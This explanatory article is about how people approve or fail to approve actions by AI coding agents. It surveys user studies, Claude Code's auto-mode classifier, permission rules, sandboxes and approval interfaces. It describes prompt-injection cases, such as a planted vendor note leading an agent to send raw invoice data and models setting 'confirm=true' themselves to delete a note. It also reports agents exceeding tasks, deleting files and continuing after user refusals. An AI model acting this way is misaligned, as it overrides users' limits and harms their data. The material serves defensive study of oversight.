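| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
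| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With a sample this large, chance would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Together with the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Wu and colleagues still list this kind of decline as a hypothesis for future studies to test.

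About 83% of testers who saw the command early in a session, before they had answered many prompts, approved it. Fatigue during the session can therefore explain only a small part of the failures.

### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than Dana would be with her company's orders. But they also knew someone was judging their work, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study can't show which effect was larger.

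How often dangerous actions appear probably matters too. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied every action of a simulated assistant and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task, whereas Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, but it does show that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

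Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was using the result to justify a product change. In its announcement, it gives no examples of the dangerous commands and doesn't say who selected them. If they resembled the commands the classifier was designed to block, the test favoured the classifier. Anthropic reports only how each side handled the dangerous commands. A program that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate.

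These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the gap, but they don't make manual approval look safe. Even if real stakes made people four times as likely to refuse, they would approve about 46% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

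Unlike the testers, these users were protecting their own systems. But they chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary ones.

### Why people approve a dangerous command

Suppose Dana is an hour into a debugging session. Her agent has asked permission to run tests, read logs and edit files, and she was right to approve each request. She wants to get back to the bug when another prompt appears. It looks like the others, but its long shell command would delete a directory she needs.

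In this situation, she sees no sign that she should look harder. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 programmers review code written by an agent, some of which had defects that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so they had little reason to check again.

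A visible failure seemed to restore participants' attention, but only briefly. They caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came straight after one in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and reviewing finished code differs from approving an action. Still, if one uneventful task can undo the effect of a visible failure, dozens of harmless approval prompts probably can too.

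The prompts are also frequent. By default, Claude Code asked for approval of every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Studies of browser warnings and other security dialogs had already found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

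Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle approvals in daily work. One worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones. "So after that, I stopped caring", the practitioner said. Another complained that reviewing every request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third had three hours to deliver a piece of work and decided not to read anything the agent produced. For all of them, the prompt interrupted their work, and approving it was the quickest way to continue.

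### Commands that attention can't decode

A user might read the whole approval prompt and still not know what the command will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little to judge by.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's Codex. A user asked it to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for both words. The prompt included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command that made the replacement. That command can rewrite any file the user is allowed to change, so choosing the option would have permitted much more than the edit.

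Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs the code in `setup.py`, which the approval prompt doesn't show. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell reads an unquoted `~` as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to notice that the `~` lacked quotation marks.

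An approval prompt may also leave out the context that makes an action dangerous. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that the prompt shows only the next step. If Dana's agent queried the orders and then copied them into a public comment, she could approve the query and the comment separately without noticing the connection.

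### What developers say about their own habits

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits.

| How they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
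| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely | 76.6% |

The last row gives some reason to think prompts can work. People who save their attention for risky requests can approve harmless ones quickly and still stop the rare disastrous one. But they must be able to recognise a risky request at a glance, and the testers in Anthropic's study approved commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. People also tend to overstate how careful they are, so Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher than the self-reported 33.6%.

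Wu and colleagues' survey is also based on self-reports. They asked developers about seven types of risky action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%. Actions in that last group could send Dana's data elsewhere.

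Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for a careless approval, because an action such as reading a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

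Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. The survey can't show what causes the gap, but it gives little reason to expect that training on agent risks would make people read prompts.

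Wu and colleagues point out that approving without close review isn't always a mistake. A user who has seen the same test command 30 times would waste effort by studying it again. Their survey measures habits, and only a test with planted dangers can show how often those habits lead people to approve harmful actions.

### Users who turn the prompts off

The 97% covers only the prompts that users see, and many users have turned some or all of them off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with permission checks off, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

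Saved rules can have nearly the same effect. Almost half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any Python program. A Python program can delete files or start other commands, so such a rule lets the agent do most of what the remaining prompts are meant to control.

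Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 cases of actual harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. The researchers used an agent to help label the causes and reviewed its work.

Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which gave the user no chance to refuse, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't give the user enough information for a sound decision. At least six involved both. Failures of the model contributed to more reports (168), as did failures of the host application's own safeguards (218).

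These counts are not enough to estimate how dangerous automatic approval is, because Zhong and colleagues don't know how many sessions used it without trouble. People are also more likely to post about a deleted home directory than about a prompt that prevented a deletion. The reports do show that both failures occur in practice, and that fixing one can worsen the other. Adding prompts gives people more to ignore and more reason to switch them off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

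Users who turn off prompts may still be paying attention. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Watching in this way is more useful for catching mistakes that develop slowly, such as a poor design for a new feature, than for stopping a command that deletes a table in a fraction of a second.

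Refusing an action may not prevent it either. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking but carried on with the task. The practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits those refusals were meant to set.

The time prompts take helps explain why people give up on them. Suppose again that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that each takes five seconds to answer. At a detection rate of 13.6%, users would answer about 7,400 prompts for every dangerous action they stopped, which would take roughly ten hours. At the 5% rate that Anthropic found late in sessions, they would answer 20,000 prompts, which would take nearly 28 hours.

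Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Asking for approval only for such changes would mean fewer prompts, and people might take each one more seriously. But Anthropic's study tested people who were answering a stream of routine requests, so it can't show how much better they would do if asked only a few times a week.

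## What should a person be shown before approving?

Even someone who reads every approval prompt can make a mistake if the prompt leaves out the fact that matters. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent follows an instruction planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

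Sending the file would break the user's instruction because of what the agent put into it several steps earlier, but nothing in the request looks wrong. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the filename is ordinary. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. They distinguish it from a local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited account, which is visible in the request itself. The user could discover the problem by opening the file, but a prompt that shows only a filename and a recipient gives them no reason to open it.

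### Four prompts for the same request

In a November 2026 study, Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting approval requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

The simplest interface briefly described the action, and another also showed the exact arguments of the tool call. A chronological log added the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done. The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but highlighted the events that led to the request and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. For `report.csv`, the statement began: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The statement didn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer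 still had to compare it with the instruction.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher number means that people found the task more demanding.

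Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger. After adjusting for the tasks, the order of the decisions and differences between participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated this second reduction at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Because the interval includes no effect, the study doesn't establish that the ledger prevents more unsafe approvals than a log with the same facts.

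The evidence that the ledger saves time compared with the log is slightly better. Decisions took about 5.4 seconds less with the ledger (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds).

Volunteers also refused somewhat more harmless requests, about one in seven with the ledger compared with one in 12 with the short description. Unsafe approvals fell much further than harmless ones, so the volunteers weren't just refusing everything. But when a violation depended on links across several steps, where the ledger might have helped most, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

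Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas dangerous requests in real work are rare, and people pay less attention when they answer one harmless prompt after another. Rarity also raises the cost of a detailed prompt. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is unsafe and that the ledger still reduces unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2%. The ledger takes 16.9 seconds longer than the short description, so the extra time for each additional unsafe action that people stop would be roughly:

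$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 16.9\ \text{s}}{0.550 - 0.242} \approx 54{,}900\ \text{s} \approx 15\ \text{hours}$$

That could be worthwhile for sending files outside a company, but hardly for every test command.

### Where the ledger gets its facts

The volunteers saw correct statements about how the agent had made each file. In real use, a program has to work this out. The ledger relies on a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and their effects, and doesn't use the agent's own account of what it did. Whenever the agent writes a file, the monitor gives that file the combined history of its inputs:

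$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup L(z_2) \cup \dots \cup L(z_k)$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the inputs, $z'$ is the new file, and $L$ is the set of sources that a file traces back to. If the agent copies `report.csv` under another name, the copy still traces back to the raw invoice rows. But a proper file of totals also traces back to those rows, because the agent has to add them up. The monitor must therefore also check how the agent derived the file.

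Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without human reviewers. Of 120 cases in which an agent was about to break an instruction, the monitor detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and reported too little evidence in six. It raised a false alarm in five of 120 harmless cases.

They also let the monitor block actions by itself. With one small model, the number of malicious runs in which the agent did something unauthorised fell from 52 of 120 to six. With another, it fell from 58 to seven. With blocking, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

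Without the user's instruction, the monitor detected 37.5% of cumulative violations, down from 86.2%, and its false alarms rose from five to 15 out of 120. A general warning that an action involves sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for showing people their original request.

Complete records mattered too. With partial records, the monitor detected 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking every uncertain case cut the share of harmless runs that agents completed to 76.7%. A monitor on Dana's laptop would also get partial records, because her code-hosting server runs on someone else's machine.

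No volunteer saw a wrong statement, so the study can't show how people would react to one. A false summary that sounds confident might lead them to approve something they would otherwise have questioned. The ledger links each statement to the events behind it, so a careful reader can check it, but this doesn't help someone who reads only the summary.

### A choice of boundaries instead of yes or no

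Better information has limited value if the only answers are too narrow or too broad. Suppose Dana's agent asks to search a project folder for prices. If she selects "allow once", she will soon see the same question again, but if she selects "always allow", many hosts will let the agent search her whole home directory.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, propose a program called ConLeash, which sits between the host and its servers and offers permissions of different widths. Dana could allow searches in one file, in its folder or in a larger part of the project. ConLeash describes each call by where its data comes from ($s$), where the data goes ($d$), whether it is sensitive ($t$), and what the call does ($e$), such as reading or deleting. A new call runs without a prompt if all four fit inside a boundary that the user has already approved:

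$$s \preceq s^{*}, \qquad d \preceq d^{*}, \qquad t \preceq t^{*}, \qquad e \preceq e^{*}$$

The stars mark the limits of the approved boundary, and $\preceq$ means "is no broader than". If Dana has allowed the agent to read ordinary files in the sales folder, it can read another one without asking. It has to ask before deleting a file there, because deletion isn't among the permitted effects. It also has to ask before reading a password file there, because that file is sensitive. Dana can also write a plain-language rule, such as one against sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash then blocks any call it recognises as a violation, even if she has approved a wider boundary.

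In a user study, 16 people each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The permissions they gave in ConLeash applied only within the boundaries they had chosen. 41.9% of tool calls ran without a prompt because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

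These figures show which permissions people chose, not how many dangerous calls they stopped. Someone who always picks the widest boundary to avoid further prompts gains little protection. A researcher also moderated every session by video call, which may have encouraged favourable answers. In additional tasks, ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

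ConLeash matched the expected decision in 98.2% of 3,538 steps in a benchmark that the researchers built. They derived the expected decisions by simulating ConLeash's own method, so the score mainly measures how consistently the program applies its definition of a boundary.

A test on 50 real sessions from six developers gives a better idea of how often people would have to answer prompts. Li and colleagues judged that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed a boundary, and ConLeash detected 278 of them. Developers would still have had to answer a prompt for about one call in five, although many crossings may have been harmless, such as a move to another project.

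The reported delay of 8.2 milliseconds per step covers only the boundary comparison. Before that, a language model has to translate the call into its four properties, which took 4.69 seconds. Preparing translations in advance could remove most of this delay, but a wrong translation can still cause a missed or unnecessary prompt. ConLeash can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", and Li and colleagues didn't design it to handle malicious servers.

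### How a risk score is computed

Dana could also use more information before she connects a server at all. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, present mcp-sec-audit, a program that searches a server's code and tool descriptions for signs that it can run commands, write files, use the network and so on. It can also run the server in a container, send it test inputs and record what it does. It then adds up what it found:

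$$R = \sum_i w_i\, c_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a weight for the severity of capability $i$, and $c_i$ is the program's confidence that the server has it. On a test tool that ran commands, handled files and used the network, the confidences were between 0.65 and 0.85. The total score was 42.5 out of 100, which counts as medium risk. The weights are in the program's rule files, not in the paper, but invented weights of 30, 15 and 10 show how such a total could arise:

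$$30 \times 0.85 + 15 \times 0.70 + 10 \times 0.65 = 25.5 + 10.5 + 6.5 = 42.5$$

The confidence score reflects how clearly the scanner has found a capability, not how likely anyone is to misuse it. It also doesn't account for the server's credentials, so a code scan would give Dana's database server the same score whether she connected it with the `admin` account or with one that can read only three columns.

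A low score can also mean that the scanner couldn't read the code. Huang and colleagues examined nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code scan found risky capabilities in both Python servers but scored all seven JavaScript servers zero because it doesn't support that language. Dana's two local servers come from npm, so the scan would probably score them zero too, and she might mistake this for a clean result.

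Running the seven JavaScript servers raised all their scores above 60. Five of them scored exactly 60.7, including one with outdated packages and another with malicious tools, so the score didn't help tell them apart. The scanner rated 92.3% of the samples low risk on a public benchmark of attacks hidden in tool descriptions. All nine servers in the other test were vulnerable, so that test can't measure how often ordinary servers would receive alarming scores.

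The list of capabilities behind the score is more useful to Dana than the 42.5 itself, because she can compare the capabilities with the server's purpose. If she learns that a calendar server can run commands, she can ask why it needs to.

### Risk tiers, and labels from the server

A few broad tiers avoid the false precision of a score. *OpenPort Protocol* by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) specifies a gateway that gives every tool one of three:

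- Low-risk tools typically only read data, or make changes that are trivial to undo.
- Medium-risk tools make changes that should be reversible or limited.
- High-risk tools delete data, export it in bulk or can do widespread damage in some other way.

A tool that counts orders would be low risk, one that updates an order's status medium, and one that drops a table high. These tiers work best for narrow tools. Dana's database server has a single tool that accepts any SQL statement, so it would have to be rated high risk even when the agent only wants to count orders. People would soon stop paying attention to a warning that appeared on every query. Zhu and colleagues evaluated the specification only with software tests, so they don't show whether tiers improve people's decisions.

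In OpenPort, the organisation that runs the application controls the gateway and its labels, whereas in MCP each server supplies its own labels. A malicious MCP server can label a deletion tool as read-only, so under the standard, clients should not trust labels unless they trust the server.

A tool's description can also be wrong without any bad intent, for example when a developer changes the code but not the description. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their code. They found mismatches in 9.93% of 19,200 tools, and at least one mismatch in 35% of the 2,214 servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

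The most common type, 35.4% of the mismatches, was a description that overstated what the code could do, which is a nuisance but seldom dangerous. Descriptions that leave out side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, are worse for someone deciding whether to approve a call. These omissions were the main problem in 24.8% of the mismatches, or about one tool in 40. In an illustration from Shi and colleagues, a tool described as only looking up the weather also stores the city and reports the query to an analytics service.

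In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry. They estimated that 70% of destructive tools had neither a label marking them as destructive nor a confirmation step of their own, with a wide interval of 43% to 88%. In 39 of the 41 open-source hosts and agent development kits they examined, labelling a tool destructive did not change whether the host asked for approval.

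Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools from their sample with 25 host applications and found that nothing enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. They calculated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every host asked for approval unless a tool's label marked it as safe. The remaining pairs involve tools whose labels wrongly mark them as safe. Their true share is probably larger than 5.4%, because the program that selected the tools missed many destructive ones.

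This policy would also produce many more unnecessary prompts. Among tools that the selection program wrongly identified as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. A host could avoid some of these prompts by trusting more labels, but it would then risk relying on a false one.

### What trust dialogs ask

Developers see a much broader question when they first open a project in a coding agent. *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, a Help Net Security article based on research by the security company Adversa AI, reports the wording four of these agents used in May 2026.

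| Agent | Wording of the dialog | Default answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks whether the user created the project or trusts it | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Lists the project's MCP servers by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Mentions MCP in general terms | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | Asks a general question about trust, without mentioning MCP | Trust |

Accepting such a dialog can start programs supplied by the project, with the same access to the machine as the user. Only Gemini CLI's dialog listed those programs, but by names the project's author had chosen. In all four dialogs, pressing Enter without reading gave the broader permission.

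An earlier version of Claude Code's dialog warned that the project could run code through MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP turned off. Later versions dropped both the warning and the option. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's position is that a user who trusts the folder consents to everything in the project, including its servers. Adversa AI accepts this boundary but questions whether the dialog gives developers enough information to consent. Its objection is persuasive, since someone might trust a colleague's code enough to read and edit it without expecting it to start running.

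The dialogs may have changed since May. Claude Code's documentation, for example, now describes a separate approval for a project's servers.

### Why an approval should lapse when the command changes

However good a prompt is, it protects Dana only if the action that runs is the one she approved. Suppose her agent asks to run this command:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
```

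The prompt shows that the command will delete 12 orders, and Dana approves it. If the agent then leaves out everything after `orders`, the command will delete every order in the table. Her approval shouldn't cover that, because she approved a different action. The ledger's design therefore ties an approval to the exact arguments the reviewer saw and requires another check if they change.

OpenPort does this with a hash, a short value that changes if the data it represents changes. The server computes the hash before the approval:

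$$h = H\big(C(t,\, x,\, I(t, x))\big)$$

Here $t$ is the tool, $x$ the arguments and $I$ the expected impact, such as the 12 orders. $C$ puts them in a standard form, so that the order of the fields doesn't affect the hash, and $H$ computes the hash. If the organisation's policy requires this check, the server recomputes the hash before running the command and refuses if the two values differ. The shortened command has different arguments and therefore a different hash, so the agent has to ask for approval again.

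Even if the command stays the same, its effect can change while it waits for approval. If customers cancel another 300 orders in the meantime, Dana's command will delete those too. OpenPort has an optional safeguard called a State Witness, which is a hash of the data the action depends on. If that data has changed by the time the command is due to run, the server rejects it.

An approval to send a file should cover only the version that the user reviewed, because the agent can replace the contents of `report.csv` without changing its name. Similarly, a server can change a tool after the user has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to detect this and recommends that clients store hashes of approved tool definitions.

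An approval also has to come from the person, not from the model. Some servers accept `confirm=true` in the model's own tool call as the person's approval. Yao and colleagues tested such a server with five low-cost models and planted an instruction to delete a note. Even when the instruction didn't mention `confirm=true`, the models set the flag themselves and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

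Making approvals expire leads to more prompts, whereas ConLeash reduces them by letting one approval cover similar calls. Approving each exact call is better suited to deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, while approving any call within a set boundary is better suited to routine reading.

What counts as a change also matters for exact approval. If the State Witness covered the whole orders table, every new order would cancel Dana's approval, and in a busy shop the deletion might never run. If it covered only the cancelled orders, she would have to decide again only when that list changed.

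## What can take the place of a prompt for every action?

ConLeash has Dana set a boundary once and then applies her decision to every call inside it. Standing rules, which many hosts already support, work in much the same way. Other substitutes require less input from her. A sandbox lets the agent act freely within fixed limits, an automated reviewer judges each action in her place, and a program predicts how she would have answered.

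### How allow, ask and deny rules combine

Claude Code has three types of permission rule. An allow rule lets matching actions run without a prompt, an ask rule requires a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. One action can match several rules, so the software needs a way to choose between them. Yan built a proxy that sits between a host and an MCP server and applies the strictest matching rule. If $M(a)$ is the set of rules that match action $a$, the decision is:

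$$D(a) = \max M(a), \qquad \text{allow} < \text{ask} < \text{deny}$$

If no rule matches, the proxy asks the user. Dana could allow queries to the order database, require a prompt for any change to its data, and deny deletion.

| Request | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count yesterday's orders | Allow | Runs |
| Mark an order as shipped | Allow, ask | Prompt |
| Drop the orders table | Allow, ask, deny | Blocked |
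| Post a comment on an issue | None | Prompt |

Under this method, a new allow rule can remove a prompt only where no ask or deny rule applies, so Dana's ban on deletion would still apply no matter how many approvals came later. But rules for shell commands match the text of a command, not its effect, so denying the deletion command `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same files.

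### How "always allow" widens an agent's authority

Each time Dana chooses "don't ask again", the host saves a rule that remains after the task ends. Her agent can do anything that any saved rule permits, so its authority grows with each such answer and shrinks only when she deletes a rule. She considered one request at a time and may never have looked at the whole list.

A rule can also start to permit more without any change to its text. Dana's settings file contains the rule `Bash(npm run build:*)`, which allows the agent to run `npm run build`. That command runs whatever the project's `package.json` file defines as "build", so anyone who edits that definition, including the agent, changes what the rule allows. In June 2026, the share of active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands was growing by about a percentage point a week, according to Anthropic.

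Claude Code's auto mode ignores saved rules that could allow any code to run, because the commands they cover would otherwise skip the automated review. These include rules for Python and other interpreters, and for package managers' run commands. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. The rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

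### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Yan's August 2026 study tested whether rules written in advance protect people better than case-by-case decisions. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, formed three groups that supervised the same 18 actions by a simulated assistant. In one group, 34 people approved or denied each action. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's tasks, including reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

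For the second group, a model had already allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model review | Wrote own rules |
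|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than the model-review group's, but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts, but choosing the rules took time, and the study found no reliable overall time saving.

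The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When excessive actions triggered prompts, participants approved 133 of 199 (66.8%), compared with 40.3% in the group prompted for every action.

Those two approval rates aren't directly comparable, because someone who had chosen "never" for deletion saw no prompts about deletion. But this can't explain the whole gap. Of all the excessive actions in the rules group, including those the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60.4% went ahead. Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the system was already protecting them, but Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so we can't tell from the study.

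Every request to read private information went beyond the tasks, so "never" would have blocked all of them without stopping any necessary work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since participants didn't know what the assistant would request, and a total ban might have stopped something useful with different tasks. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones.

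Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison a little. Among the 94 participants from the randomised stage, the gap was similar, at 25.0 points, though only 16 of them had written rules. The participants had nothing of their own at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes.

In the study, Yan decided in advance which type each action belonged to. The proxy uses a language model to do this, based on each tool's name, description and inputs. In a test on tools that people had labelled, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it shouldn't have. The model classifies each tool rather than each call, so a rule against deletion could stop Dana's all-purpose database tool from even counting orders.

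### Sandboxes in which commands need no approval

Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands works as follows.

1. The user sets the directories that commands can use and the network addresses they can contact.
2. The operating system enforces these limits on each command and on any program it starts.
3. Commands that stay within the limits run without a prompt.
4. If a command tries to go beyond them, the user receives a notification.

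Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The remaining prompts should also be more informative, because most would concern attempts to cross the sandbox's boundary. But the figure comes from one company, and it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or how carefully people read the remaining prompts.

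The sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Anthropic explains that a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's SSH keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the machine, according to Anthropic's documentation. Dana's database server would therefore be outside the sandbox. To confine it as well, she could run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

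Neither AgentBound nor even a complete sandbox can check whether a permitted action is what the user wanted. An agent allowed to change the project folder can still overwrite a week of unsaved work there.

A sandbox also replaces some prompts with configuration work. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation. If Dana gets tired of this work and opens the sandbox to every address, she loses much of the protection but sees no additional prompts.

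### What Claude Code's reviewer sees

Auto mode gives the decision to a second model, which can consider what the user asked for. Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's own settings file can't turn it on. Each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code checks the user's permission rules, leaving out the very broad allow rules. A matching allow or deny rule settles the matter.
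2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools, goes to a classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.
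5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a non-interactive run there is nobody to ask, so Claude Code stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

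This makes some mistakes harder to detect. Suppose Dana asks her agent to delete yesterday's test orders. The agent looks up the order numbers and proposes to delete those orders. The classifier sees Dana's request and the deletion command, but not the lookup results, so it can't check whether the numbers belong to test orders. Anthropic tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and tool results, but it then did worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's request. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

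The classifier applies more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions. It also has instructions for interpreting consent. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in. Users can add other trusted services, but the classifier may then approve transfers to them that it would previously have blocked.

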